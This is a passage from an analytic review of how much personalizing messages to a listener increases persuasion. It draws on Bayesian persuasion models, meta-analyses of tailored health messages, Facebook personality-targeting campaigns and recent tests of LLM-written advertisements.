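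In *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) prove that a sender who is slightly unsure of a listener's preferences loses little in almost every version of the model. Their counterexample is a job candidate who is equally likely to be qualified or not, and who suggests referees to influence what the recruiter learns. A long contract is worth 1 to the candidate and a short one 0.1. If the recruiter is exactly indifferent between the two contracts for a qualified candidate, and resolves the tie in the candidate's favour, full honesty is worth 0.5. If the recruiter even slightly prefers the short contract, no evidence can win the long one, and the candidate gets less than 0.1. Knowing the recruiter's preference would not help, because that preference lowers the most the candidate can get.

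Uncertainty about what a listener already believes works in much the same way. The economist Svetlana Kosterina models a drug company that designs a trial without knowing the regulator's prior, and so plans for the least favourable one. In the courtroom, a prosecutor who thinks the judge's prior could be as low as 0.2 could incriminate at most one in four innocent defendants. If 30% of defendants are guilty, this caution reduces the conviction rate from 60% to 47.5%.

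Repeated interaction can replace some of this knowledge. In *Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (2021), a sender makes recommendations without knowing at first how common each state of the world is, and learns this from experience. Over *T* rounds the total loss grows no faster than √(*T* log *T*), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. An initial lack of knowledge therefore need not matter much in a long relationship, although this sender learns about the world rather than about the listener's mind.

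### Listeners who start from different beliefs

Under the averaging rule, a sender who only wants to raise the listener's average belief cannot do so by choosing the evidence, because the payoff graph is a straight line and the string lies flat on it. Yet in the survey experiments discussed earlier, many messages moved average attitudes in the sender's direction. A single article can move a Bayesian reader that way if its arguments are better than she expected. But if messages usually move people the way their senders want, readers must either have started with different beliefs from the sender's or have failed to allow for how the sender chose the arguments.

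Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (2016) is about the first possibility. In its example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects.

| Benefit of the project | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 40% |
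| 2 | 5% | 50% |
| Expected benefit | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The bureaucrat is already far more enthusiastic than the politician thinks he should be, so revealing the truth would probably disappoint him. The politician can still gain by commissioning a pilot study that shows only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, the bureaucrat's expectation falls from 1.7 to 1.5. If it is not, he rules out this middle value and his expectation rises to 1.83. The politician considers the second result 90% likely, so he expects the bureaucrat's expectation to average 0.9 × 1.83 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.8. The bureaucrat considers it only 60% likely, so he calculates an average of 1.7, the same as his current expectation.

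The averaging rule still holds from the listener's point of view, but not from the sender's. Alonso and Câmara show that when there are at least three possible facts and the listener's action depends smoothly on an expected value, a sender can gain from almost any difference in priors. To choose the right study, the politician needs to know what the bureaucrat believes about each possibility, not just his overall enthusiasm. This is a stronger reason for a detailed user model than anything in the courtroom example.

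Whether the politician really gains depends on whose prior is accurate. If the bureaucrat's is, average effort stays at 1.7. Similarly, if 50% of defendants are guilty but the judge still starts from 30%, the original investigation leads to convictions in 71% of cases instead of 60%. If only 10% are guilty, the rate falls to 49%. Disagreement therefore raises the cap when evidence favouring the sender is more common than the listener expects, and lowers it when that evidence is rarer. Alonso and Câmara also show that disagreement changes only how likely the sender thinks each result is, and gives the sender no new ways to influence beliefs.

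### Senders who break their promises

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor cannot hide or distort the results. They consider this realistic where the law requires disclosure, where researchers must register clinical trials in advance, or where customers can try a product themselves. Most persuaders can hide or distort results, but that freedom doesn't help them against a Bayesian listener. A prosecutor who could say anything would always say "guilty", so the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication with the same listener. Relaxing the commitment assumption can therefore lower the cap but not raise it.

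How much a lack of full commitment lowers the cap depends on what the listener can infer. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who commits publicly to one experiment but can run more in private and report only the convenient results. If the sender would benefit from doing this and the listener is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run, the sender always does worse than under full commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes cases in which the sender loses nothing, because the listener correctly allows for selective disclosure. This requires that the listener respond to silence with the action the sender likes least.

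Personalization probably makes the commitment problem worse. Many people can check whether a public study followed its announced design, but someone who receives a private message can't see what other people received, or what she would have received if the facts had been different. A fully rational listener should therefore trust a private message less, and this loss of trust could reduce the sender's influence by more than tailoring the message increases it.

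### Laboratory tests and credulous listeners

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested the model in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022), with an experiment that included the judge example. The sender first announced publicly how messages would depend on the facts, then learned the facts and could secretly revise the plan. The researchers varied the probability that the message would come from the original plan, starting at a low value and going up to 100%. In some versions senders could lie, and in others they could only withhold information.

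Senders and receivers both understood much of the logic. Receivers responded more strongly to the announced plan when it was more likely to bind the sender. As the theory predicts, stronger commitment made communication more informative when senders could lie and less informative when they could only withhold information. But the theory also predicts that under full commitment senders convey the same amount of information whether or not they can lie, and in the experiment those who could lie conveyed less. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders behaved as if their plan would not bind them. Such senders persuade less than the cap allows.

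Results from other laboratory studies they review fit the theory better. Aristidou and coauthors found that senders' strategies were, on average, close to the predicted ones. Nguyen let senders choose from a short list of ready-made strategies, and a large fraction chose the best one given how receivers actually behaved. These experiments mainly test whether people can find and respond to a good signal, rather than what a sender gains by learning who the listener is.

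Mistakes by listeners can raise the cap. Fréchette and colleagues cite several older experiments in which listeners were too trusting of senders who could lie, and others in which listeners were not suspicious enough when a sender stayed silent. A judge who believed every accusation would convict 100% of defendants, so the 60% cap would not apply to her.

However, a higher cap does not necessarily mean a larger gain from personalization. Suppose some judges are credulous and the rest are Bayesians who convict when the probability of guilt reaches 0.5. The prosecutor could declare every defendant guilty and attach the report of the original investigation. The credulous judges would believe the declaration, and the others would ignore it and read the report. The same document would get the most convictions possible from both groups, so the prosecutor would gain nothing from knowing which judges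 were credulous.

Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, model a more specific mistake. Their listener knows how common each of two features is but ignores the connection between them. Suppose half the brands of a medicine work, half cause drowsiness, and these are always the same brands. A patient who thinks the two features are unrelated considers all four combinations equally likely. The seller can then say, truthfully and about every brand, "If it makes you drowsy, it works." That rules out one of the four combinations, and the patient's belief that the medicine works rises from one half to two thirds. Her belief rises for every brand, which the averaging rule would forbid if she understood the connection. A patient who does understand it already knows that the sentence is true, so her belief doesn't change, and the seller can print the sentence on every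 box. Knowing the individual patient would help the seller only if other patients made different mistakes and needed a different sentence.

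## Meta-analyses of tailored health messages

Since the late 1980s, health researchers have randomly assigned people to receive tailored or untailored advice on smoking, exercise, diet and cancer screening, then checked their behavior, in some trials up to two years later. These trials measure how much more advice changes behavior when it is tailored to a person's questionnaire answers. Meta-analyses pool the results of many trials into one average, usually giving larger trials more weight.

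### How a computer tailors a letter

Suppose a smoker reports in a questionnaire that she smokes 15 cigarettes a day, has twice failed to quit and is afraid of gaining weight. A computer program then assembles a letter from a library of short paragraphs, using rules such as "if the main worry is weight, add the paragraph about snacks". The letter greets her by name, tells her how her smoking compares with that of other women her age, and discusses weight but no other worries. The greeting is personalization in the narrow sense that some health researchers use, the comparison is feedback, and the choice of worries is content matching. According to *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (2008), these strategies can help get people to take the message in and can change the causes of the behaviour.

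*The Effects of Computer-Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages in Family Practice Settings* (Strecher, Kreuter and colleagues, 1994) gives a simpler reason for tailoring. Ordinary booklets are meant to reach as many readers as possible, so they are often long and full of information many readers don't need. A tailored letter may do better partly because it is shorter.

Later programs moved online. In *Effects of a Web-Based Tailored Multiple-Lifestyle Intervention for Adults*, 5,055 Dutch adults answered questions about exercise, vegetables, fruit, alcohol and smoking, and learned which national guidelines they met. Two thirds also got tailored motivational advice, either on one unhealthy habit at a time or on all of them at once. The control group got only the personal feedback on guidelines, so the trial tested only what the motivational advice added.

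Psychological theories guide the choice of questions in the questionnaire. The Transtheoretical Model describes stages of behavior change, from not considering a change to maintaining it, so a smoker who has never thought of quitting gets different paragraphs from one who has set a quit date. The Health Belief Model leads to questions about how serious people think a risk is and what stops them from acting on it.

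Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* that this kind of tailoring assumes everyone wants much the same things, such as good health, and corrects whatever belief is holding a person back. But someone who cares little about health might still use sunscreen to look better. An argument about appearance might persuade that person when more facts about cancer would do little. Fitting messages to such differences in goals and values is called motivational matching.

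### Pooled effects on one scale

*Does tailoring matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) pooled 57 studies of tailored print materials, with 58,454 participants, and found an average effect on health behaviour of *r* = 0.074. *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change* (Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi, 2010) covered 88 programs and found significant effects on all four behaviours it examined (smoking, physical activity, diet and mammography). *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* reports the mammography result from that meta-analysis: 56% of women in the tailored groups were screened regularly, compared with 50% in the control groups.

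Lustria, Noar and colleagues (2013) pooled 40 studies of web programs, with 20,180 participants in total, and found *d* = 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.17). The largest meta-analysis, by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, covers 702 experiments on motivational matching, with 206,482 participants. It includes attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour, and consumer and political messages as well as health messages. The average effect was *r* = 0.20 (0.18 to 0.22).

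These effect sizes can be put on one scale by converting *r* to *d* = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²), and then *d* to an odds ratio whose natural logarithm is 1.81 × *d*. For tailored print, *r* = 0.074 becomes *d* = 0.15 and an odds ratio of 1.31. If 10 smokers in 100 would quit without tailoring, their odds of quitting are 10 ÷ 90, or 0.111. With tailoring, the odds are 1.31 times as high, or 0.145, which is 12.7 quitters in 100.

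| Type of message | *d* | Extra quitters per 100, if 10 would quit anyway | Extra screenings per 100, if 50 would attend anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored print | 0.15 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Tailored web programs | 0.14 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Computer-tailored advice on mammography | 0.13 | not applicable | 6 |
| Motivational matching | 0.40 | 8.8 | 17.5 |

The three estimates for health programs are close together. Two or three extra quitters per 100 smokers is a worthwhile result for a letter that a computer can write, but it leaves the great majority still smoking.

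The effect of motivational matching is almost three times as large. One possible reason is that, in the economic models, knowledge of a listener is most useful when people want different things. But the experiments on motives also differ from the health trials in what they compared, what they measured and when.

### What the control group received

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues excluded control groups that received no message or an unrelated one. They note that the earlier meta-analyses were less strict. The *d* of 0.15 for tailored print therefore combines the gain from personalization with the effect of getting any advice at all.

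The choice of control group makes a big difference in trials of exercise messages. Of twelve such trials, six had control groups that received no message about exercise, and all six found a significant benefit from the tailored one. The other six used a generic exercise message, and only one of them found a significant benefit, although four had results that favored tailoring. A modest benefit could easily have gone undetected in trials of ordinary size. *Computer-tailored physical activity behavior change interventions targeting adults* (Neville, O'Hara and Milat, 2009) found only two studies that compared tailored with generic information delivered by the same technology, and neither detected a difference.

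Programs against smoking and drinking show a similar pattern. *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease* summarizes Rooke and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 34 trials of computer-delivered programs. The average effect was *d* = 0.22 when the control group got a placebo, such as attention without treatment, and 0.10 when it got another active program. These figures are for whole programs rather than tailoring alone, and the same paper rates the meta-analysis as critically low in quality.

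Even a comparison with a generic message on the same topic may be unfair, because tailored programs often involve more contact with participants or more careful writing. According to *Efficacy of tailored-print interventions to promote physical activity*, only some trials matched the two groups for format, underlying theory and number of contacts, and to varying degrees. Broekhuizen, Kroeze and colleagues (2012) reviewed randomized trials of computer-tailored advice on exercise and diet, and could not tell whether tailoring itself or better design explained the benefits they found.

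The mere appearance of personal attention may also matter. In one experiment, 240 adult smokers received booklets with identical advice about smoking, but some booklets looked as if they had been written for the individual reader. Smokers rated the booklets more highly the more personalized they looked, but there was only a trend toward greater readiness to change.

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues give separate averages for different comparison messages, all of which were meant to persuade.

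| Matched messages compared with | *r* | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that conflict with the reader's motives | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Other mismatched messages | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Messages unrelated to the reader's motives | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Generic messages | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Mixed messages with something for several kinds of reader | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Messages matched to fewer characteristics | 0.16 | 0.32 |

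The advantage of tailored messages over generic ones is a little more than half their advantage over messages that conflict with the reader's motives. These averages come from different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain part of the gap. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, measured the benefit of matching and the harm of mismatching within the same experiments, using samples of American adults. Giving liberals a conservative appeal, or conservatives a liberal one, reduced persuasion more than giving people an appeal to their own side increased it. A campaign could avoid that harm without personal data by using a neutral message.

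A *d* of 0.35 over generic messages is still a larger gain than almost anything in the political experiments described earlier. This comparison calls for some caution because the typical generic message in this literature was written or chosen to suit the average person as researchers imagined them, while Tappin and colleagues, and Sorace and colleagues, used the winner of a large test. Mixed messages did no better than other generic ones, which is some evidence that including an argument for everyone can't replace tailoring. In a short text, though, each extra appeal takes space from the others and may put some readers off.

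### Matching without a user model

Many of the 702 experiments did not adapt the message to the person. Some matched it to the product, for example by promoting air conditioners as useful and greeting cards as a way to keep friends. With this approach, an advertiser can show everybody the same advertisement for each product. In other experiments, people first did a task that made them think about a topic such as safety, then read a message about it. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues call both techniques context matching. Its average effect was *r* = 0.22, significantly larger than the 0.17 for messages matched to personal characteristics.

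Matching the message to the product, or putting readers in the right frame of mind first, worked at least as well as learning who the readers were. The headline figure of 0.20 therefore slightly overstates what a user model contributed.

### Self-reports and fading effects

People who have just received personal feedback on their diet may report eating better than they do, because they know they should. Most health trials rely on such self-reports, and Broekhuizen and colleagues call for more objective measures. But the average effect of motivational matching was larger on behaviour that researchers observed (*r* = 0.18, from 62 studies) than on behaviour that participants reported (0.08, from 56 studies). This doesn't show that self-reports understate the truth, because many of the self-report studies were smoking trials, which target a stubborn habit and often follow people for months.

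The figure for self-reported behaviour is also nearly identical to the 0.074 for tailored print. Once the outcome and the type of study are similar, matching to motives no longer looks three times as effective as ordinary tailoring.

People's opinions of tailored messages are a poor guide to how well the messages work. *How effective is tailored print communication?*, a review of early trials, found that people read and remembered tailored materials better than similar untailored ones, and that the tailored materials led to more behaviour change in six of eight comparisons. In *The Efficacy of Tailored Interventions* (Ryan and Lauver, 2002), people again preferred tailored information and remembered more of it, but it was more effective than standard information in only half of the studies.

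Krebs and colleagues also found that effects shrank after programs ended. Lustria and colleagues found that the average effect at follow-up (*d* = 0.16) was similar to the one at the end of the programs, but trials with longer follow-up had weaker effects. Research on motives provides very little evidence about duration. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues had 2,194 estimates of effects on attitudes measured on the day people saw the message, nine from one to six months later, and none after that. For intentions, they had 2,322 estimates from the same day and one from beyond six months. The *d* of 0.40 therefore mostly measures how people felt within minutes or hours of reading a message.

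### Missing studies

If journals prefer positive results, a meta-analysis of published studies will overstate the effect. This bias is worst for small studies, because they reach statistical significance only when they find a large effect. The experiments on motives averaged 294 participants. With two equal groups of 147, a difference has to be at least 0.23 standard deviations to be significant, so a study of a true effect of 0.15 would usually miss significance. The print trials averaged about 1,025 participants, which lowers the threshold to 0.12. Some of the earliest trials were far smaller. Strecher and colleagues ran one with 51 people and another with 197.

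To check for bias, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues compared published articles with dissertations. The articles reported slightly larger effects, but the difference was not significant. Of 152 tests for various sources of bias, 32 were significant, with 18 pointing to inflated effects and 14 to understated ones. The team also used funnel plots, which show each study's effect against its precision. If a plot has many small studies on the favourable side and few on the other, this suggests that unfavourable results went unpublished. The plots were mostly symmetrical, but many tests of whether a message's effect depended on the reader fell just inside the threshold for significance, which is a warning sign of bias.

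These checks make it unlikely that publication bias explains the whole effect. They can't rule out that the effect is substantially exaggerated, because the results vary so much that the checks are hard to interpret, and very few researchers registered their plans in advance.

The effect of matching varies widely between studies. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's effect is likely to fall, runs from *r* = −0.38 to 0.66. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimate that roughly half of matching effects are 0.20 or larger, and about one in ten is −0.20 or lower, meaning the matched message does clearly worse than the alternative. They recommend testing matched messages before using them widely.

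### Which information helped

Noar and colleagues found that the effect of tailored print depended on which theoretical concepts the program used, how many it used, and whether it also used demographics or past behaviour. The choice of theory may matter less than its advocates hope. *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* (Hao, Goetze and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 24 studies of people with or at risk of long-term conditions and found that the theory behind a program mostly made no significant difference.

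Reassessing people during a program seems more promising. Krebs and colleagues found that, over time, programs that reassessed people and updated their advice gained an advantage over programs that assessed them only once. Lustria and colleagues found no such advantage in online programs. *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum* suggests this is because most of the online programs that reassessed people dealt with chronic illness, where behaviour is harder to change and follow-up is longer.

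Messages matched to motives measured by questionnaire had an average effect of *r* = 0.17, compared with 0.14 for messages matched to motives inferred from group membership, such as nationality. The difference was not significant. Measurement should reduce errors, because many Americans, for example, hold less individualistic values than the national stereotype implies. However, the two kinds of study also differed in other ways, and the few experiments that compared the methods directly tended to favour measurement.

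The evidence also conflicts on whether it helps to know more about each person. When experimenters randomly assigned people to messages matched to more or fewer characteristics, those matched to more had larger effects, by an average of *r* = 0.16. Comparisons across studies show the opposite, but they are misleading because researchers almost always measured the effect of single-characteristic messages on the same day, while studies that used ten or more characteristics nearly always waited at least a month. In the political advertising experiment by Tappin and colleagues, matching on more than one characteristic added nothing. The health and consumer results are therefore the better evidence that richer user models can still add something, although messages matched to several characteristics may simply contain more arguments.

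### Decades of simple user models

The programs behind these averages used very little information about each person. *Key Elements and Theoretical Foundations for the Design and Delivery of Text Messages* (2025) reviewed messages that remind patients to take their medication. Researchers tailored the messages in some way in 64% of the studies, but this often meant using the patient's name, choosing when to send the texts, or addressing the three obstacles the patient had ranked highest in a questionnaire. These methods all use far less information than a record of what a person has said over months of conversation would provide.

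Researchers also rarely test the tailoring separately. Of the 27 tailored digital programs in *Tailoring in eHealth lifestyle interventions targeting people with cardiometabolic conditions*, only four were compared with untailored versions.

The trials therefore provide little evidence about how much a much better model of each person could add. They do limit what to expect from a questionnaire and a library of prewritten paragraphs, even in programs that psychologists designed carefully and tested on tens of thousands of people. Delivery became easier when programs moved from paper to the web, but the average effect on health behaviour stayed at about 0.15 standard deviations, and some of that effect came from comparisons with people who had received no advice.

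## Personality targeting in real advertising campaigns

Facebook advertisers who want to match messages to personality can't give people a questionnaire first, as health programs can, so they have to infer personality from what people do online.

Survey results suggested that personality targeting could increase sales. *Personalized Persuasion* (Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen, 2012) tested five advertisements for the same mobile phone, each framed around the concerns of people who score high on one of the Big Five traits. People preferred advertisements that more closely fitted their personality, but the study did not measure sales. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea on Facebook by counting clicks and purchases.

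### Facebook likes as a stand-in for personality

Facebook let advertisers select users by the pages they liked, but not by personality. Matz and colleagues used data from myPersonality, a Facebook app that had collected the likes of millions of users and their scores on a 100-item personality test. For each page, they calculated the average personality of the people who liked it, then picked the pages with the most extreme averages. People who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be more extraverted, and people who liked "Stargate" or "Computers" tended to be more introverted. The researchers entered these pages into Facebook's advertising system, which showed the advertisements to people associated with at least one of them.

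A single like gives a very coarse model of a user. People who liked the pages used to target extraverts averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean on extraversion, and those who liked the pages for introverts averaged only 0.20 below it. If scores varied as much within each audience as in the whole population, about 71% of the "extraverts" and 58% of the "introverts" were on the expected side of the average. Matz and colleagues call their results a conservative estimate because a person's full history of likes reveals much more than a single one.

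### Purchases, installs and the best single advertisement

The first campaign promoted a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five advertisements for extraverts and five for introverts. The Psychologist quotes one tagline of each kind: "Dance like no one's watching, but they totally are" and "Beauty doesn't have to shout". The extraverted and introverted audiences each received both kinds. The campaign reached 3.1 million women in a week and led to 390 purchases. The table gives purchases per 100,000 women reached, with the two audiences weighted equally in the last column.

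| | Introverted audience | Extraverted audience | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introvert advertisements | 15.9 | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| Extravert advertisements | 8.1 | 14.4 | 11.3 |
| Matching advertisements | 15.9 | 14.4 | 15.1 |
| Mismatched advertisements | 8.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 |

Women who saw a matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one, but matching produced only one extra purchase for roughly every 19,000 women reached. That can still be worth a lot to a retailer, since the campaign's cost per purchase works out to about £8 with matching advertisements and £13 with mismatched ones.

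A more realistic alternative to matching is sending the introvert advertisements to all the women, since no retailer would deliberately mismatch them. This requires no personality data and would have produced 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women. Matching added 1.5 purchases per 100,000, or 11%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 3.3, so the true gain could be zero. Most of the advantage in the headline figure came from the poor sales of extravert advertisements to introverts.

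Matching advertisements to personality made no difference to clicks. Introverts clicked slightly more often on the extravert advertisements than on the introvert ones, but bought only half as often after seeing them, a difference that an advertiser looking only at clicks would have missed.

The second campaign promoted a crossword app with two advertisements, a conventional one for people low in openness and another for people high in openness. It reached 84,176 people and led to 500 installs. The odds of installing were 1.31 times as high when the advertisement matched the person's openness as when it didn't. This effect came almost entirely from people low in openness, of whom 0.96% installed the app after seeing the conventional advertisement and 0.41% after seeing the other one. People high in openness also installed it slightly more often after the conventional advertisement (0.54%)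 than after their own (0.48%), although the difference was not significant. Showing everybody the conventional advertisement would therefore have led to at least as many installs as matching. However, each group clicked more often on its own advertisement, and matching led to about 14% more clicks than showing everybody the better of the two would have.

Only the third campaign used an ordinary generic message. A games company usually advertised its bubble-shooter game with the words "Ready? FIRE!" to people who liked similar games. These people were more introverted than average, so the researchers tried a calmer text that began "Phew! Hard day?" With the new text, 0.37% of the people reached installed the game, compared with 0.32% with the old one, a difference of one install per 2,000 people. The calmer text may simply have been better written, though Matz and colleagues report additional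 evidence that the text's general appeal does not explain the whole difference. Either way, the company could get this benefit by sending all its customers the same text, based on their average personality.

A better user model might have increased the gain in the beauty campaign. The introvert advertisements led by 7.7 purchases per 100,000 among introverts and trailed by 3.0 among extraverts. If this lead falls steadily as extraversion rises, it is 4.8 for a woman of average extraversion and drops by 14.5 with each standard deviation of extraversion. With those values for *D* and *v*, the earlier formula for two unequal messages gives a gain of 3.7 purchases per 100,000. A retailer who knew every woman's extraversion exactly would then sell about 25% more than with the best single set of advertisements. This is a rough extrapolation from 390 purchases, and Matz and colleagues say nobody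 has established whether the effect of matching is linear.

### Who saw which advertisement

In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018), Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that the studies had not randomly assigned people to advertisements. The researchers running the studies chose the audiences, but Facebook's delivery system determined which members of each audience saw which advertisement.

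Each time Facebook can show someone an advertisement, it runs an auction to choose which one. The auction weighs how much each advertiser will pay and how likely the person is to respond to each advertisement, as estimated by Facebook's models. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people.

Suppose a city advertises bus passes, and 1% of students and 3% of pensioners buy one whichever advertisement they see. The delivery system shows a picture of a party to an audience of 80% students and 20% pensioners, and a picture of a garden to an audience of 20% students and 80% pensioners. Then 1.4% of the people who see the party picture buy a pass, compared with 2.6% of those who see the garden picture. The garden picture looks almost twice as persuasive, although the two are equally effective.

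Researchers have since seen such skews on Facebook. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) found that an advertiser's budget and an advertisement's content both affected the gender and racial makeup of its audience, even when the advertiser did not intend this. Delivery was also uneven in the crossword campaign, where the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people low in openness and the mismatched one reached 8,926.

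Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their effects. The beauty campaign gives this reply some support. Each kind of advertisement sold more in the audience whose personality it matched, even after the researchers allowed for age. If the delivery system had merely found better customers for the introvert advertisements, those would have sold more in both audiences. Optimization could explain the result only if the system had found better customers for whichever advertisements matched the audience.

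Facebook's delivery system is designed to find people who respond to a particular advertisement, so it may have picked out the women in the introverted audience who were most likely to buy after seeing a quiet one. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that matching advertisements, delivered by Facebook, sold more than mismatched ones, but much weaker evidence that the same woman was more likely to buy because an advertisement suited her personality. They also had no control group that saw no advertisement, so nobody can tell how many buyers would have bought anyway.

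### Why Meta's A/B tests are not randomized experiments

Meta, Facebook's parent company, offers an A/B test that randomly divides users into groups, each of which can see only one of the advertisements. The delivery system still decides who within each group sees it, so the people who see each advertisement may not be comparable even though the groups are. According to *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024), a researcher then cannot separate the effect of the advertisement from the effect of the platform's choice of viewers. Cornil, a business school researcher, told UBC Sauder that even the people who built the algorithms cannot fully explain why a particular consumer got a particular advertisement.

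Meta's lift tests, by contrast, randomly withhold a campaign from some users but run the delivery process for them as usual until just before the advertisement would appear. Comparing the two groups gives a valid estimate of the campaign's effect on the people it is aimed at. Lift tests still don't allow a fair comparison of two advertisements, because each may reach a different audience.

In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured how large the problem is. Four of the five authors work for Meta, and the fifth, Brett Gordon, co-wrote the 2018 critique. They compared the groups in each test on 86 characteristics, including age, gender and the 72 numbers Meta uses to summarize a user's behaviour for advertising. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the groups differed by more than 0.2 standard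 deviations.

| Type of test | Share with a difference above 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Lift tests | 0.16% |
| All A/B tests | 22% |
| A/B tests with the same audience, budget and bidding, seeking purchases or similar actions | 14.4% |
| A/B tests with the same audience, budget and bidding, seeking awareness | 5.1% |
| Awareness tests with one still image and about one view per person | 0% |

Delivery diverges most when an advertiser asks Meta to find people who will act, because the system is then more selective about who sees each ad than when the advertiser asks only for wide reach. But only three of the 181,890 A/B tests met the strictest conditions in the last row. Burtch and colleagues searched two years of records and found 17 more, with similar results, and added one of their own. They caution that even these settings cannot guarantee balanced groups.

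They also defend the ordinary A/B test as a tool for advertisers. A company that will keep using Meta's delivery system wants to know which advertisement sells more under that system, and cares little whether the difference comes from the words or the audience. Research on persuasion, however, must separate those two effects.

### Cambridge Analytica and political advertisements

Shortly after the beauty campaign became public, the Cambridge Analytica scandal made psychological targeting famous. The firm's group had claimed in marketing material that it held more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults. Some of the firm's data came from the academic Alex Kogan, according to *Weapons of Mass Persuasion* in Behavioral Scientist. Michal Kosinski, who co-wrote the Facebook study and never worked for the firm, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the study confirmed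 that psychological targeting is an effective tool of digital mass persuasion.

Britain's Information Commissioner investigated the firm and wrote to Parliament in 2020 that the figure of 5,000 pieces of data appeared to be an exaggeration, that the firm relied mainly on widely available techniques, and that some of its own staff doubted the accuracy of its predictions. The inquiry was about data protection and did not measure whether the advertisements changed any votes. An effect on cosmetics sales is also weak evidence of an effect on votes, because a shopper may buy on impulse, while most voters have long-standing loyalties and hear from both sides.

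Zarouali and colleagues (2022) tested personality-tailored political advertisements more directly. An algorithm estimated participants' extraversion from text they had written, and the researchers then showed them an advertisement that either did or did not match that estimate. Matching advertisements were more persuasive. Random assignment rules out the delivery problem, but the comparison is again with mismatched advertisements rather than a good generic one.

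*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* used real advertisements drawn from 1,552 political messages that British Facebook users could have seen between 2019 and 2021. A language model estimated how much each would appeal to people high or low in openness. Participants found advertisements that matched their own openness more persuasive, even when pop-ups warned them about microtargeting. Knowing why they received a message may not change people's opinion of it if they like it because it suits them. The study again measured judgments of the messages, not votes.

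### Advertisements written by AI

Writing a separate advertisement for each personality used to require designers and copywriters. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could replace them. They showed 400 participants advertisements aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism, some written by human experts and some by AI. Those whose personality matched the advertisements chose the AI version 51.1% of the time and the human version 48.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

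A second experiment, with 800 people, tested advertisements using appeals that should work on almost anyone, such as citing authority or what most people do. Participants preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time. AI therefore had a clearer advantage over humans in writing for everybody than in writing for a personality type. This comparison is only suggestive, because the second experiment also included AI-made images, and neither experiment compared personalized advertisements with generic ones. If AI does improve generic advertisements more, a gain from personalization becomes harder to achieve, even though AI makes personalization cheaper, because personalized advertisements have to outperform better generic ones.

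El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, compared personalized with generic advertisements on Meta's platforms in Britain. They personalized by age and gender rather than personality because Meta reports results for those traits. Three language models wrote 780 advertisements for articles in *The Guardian*. The researchers used AI ratings to help choose the best ones for a single travel article, then tested them on women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over.

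Each group had five variants: a picture without text, the picture with generic text, and the picture with one of three personalized texts. The first personalized text changed the tone, for example making it livelier for young adults. The second added themes not in the article, such as nostalgia for older readers. The third emphasized parts of the article likely to interest the group, so the text for a piece about hiking might stress endurance for men and scenery for women. The table shows the percentage of people reached who liked, shared, saved or otherwise interacted with each variant.

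| | Picture only | Generic text | Changed tone | Added themes | Changed emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 or over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

None of the three strategies significantly increased engagement overall, and changing the tone significantly reduced it among older adults. But each variant reached only 482 to 816 people, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Across all four groups, about 22.0% of people engaged with the personalized texts and 20.6% with the generic ones. The difference of 1.4 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 3.2, which includes both no gain and a relative increase of about 15%.

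The picture without any text also averaged 20.6%, so the generic text did no better than no text, which suggests that most people were reacting to the picture. Such a test is a poor way to find out which words work best. Engagement is also only loosely related to persuasion, because someone may share an article they already agree with or comment on one they dislike.

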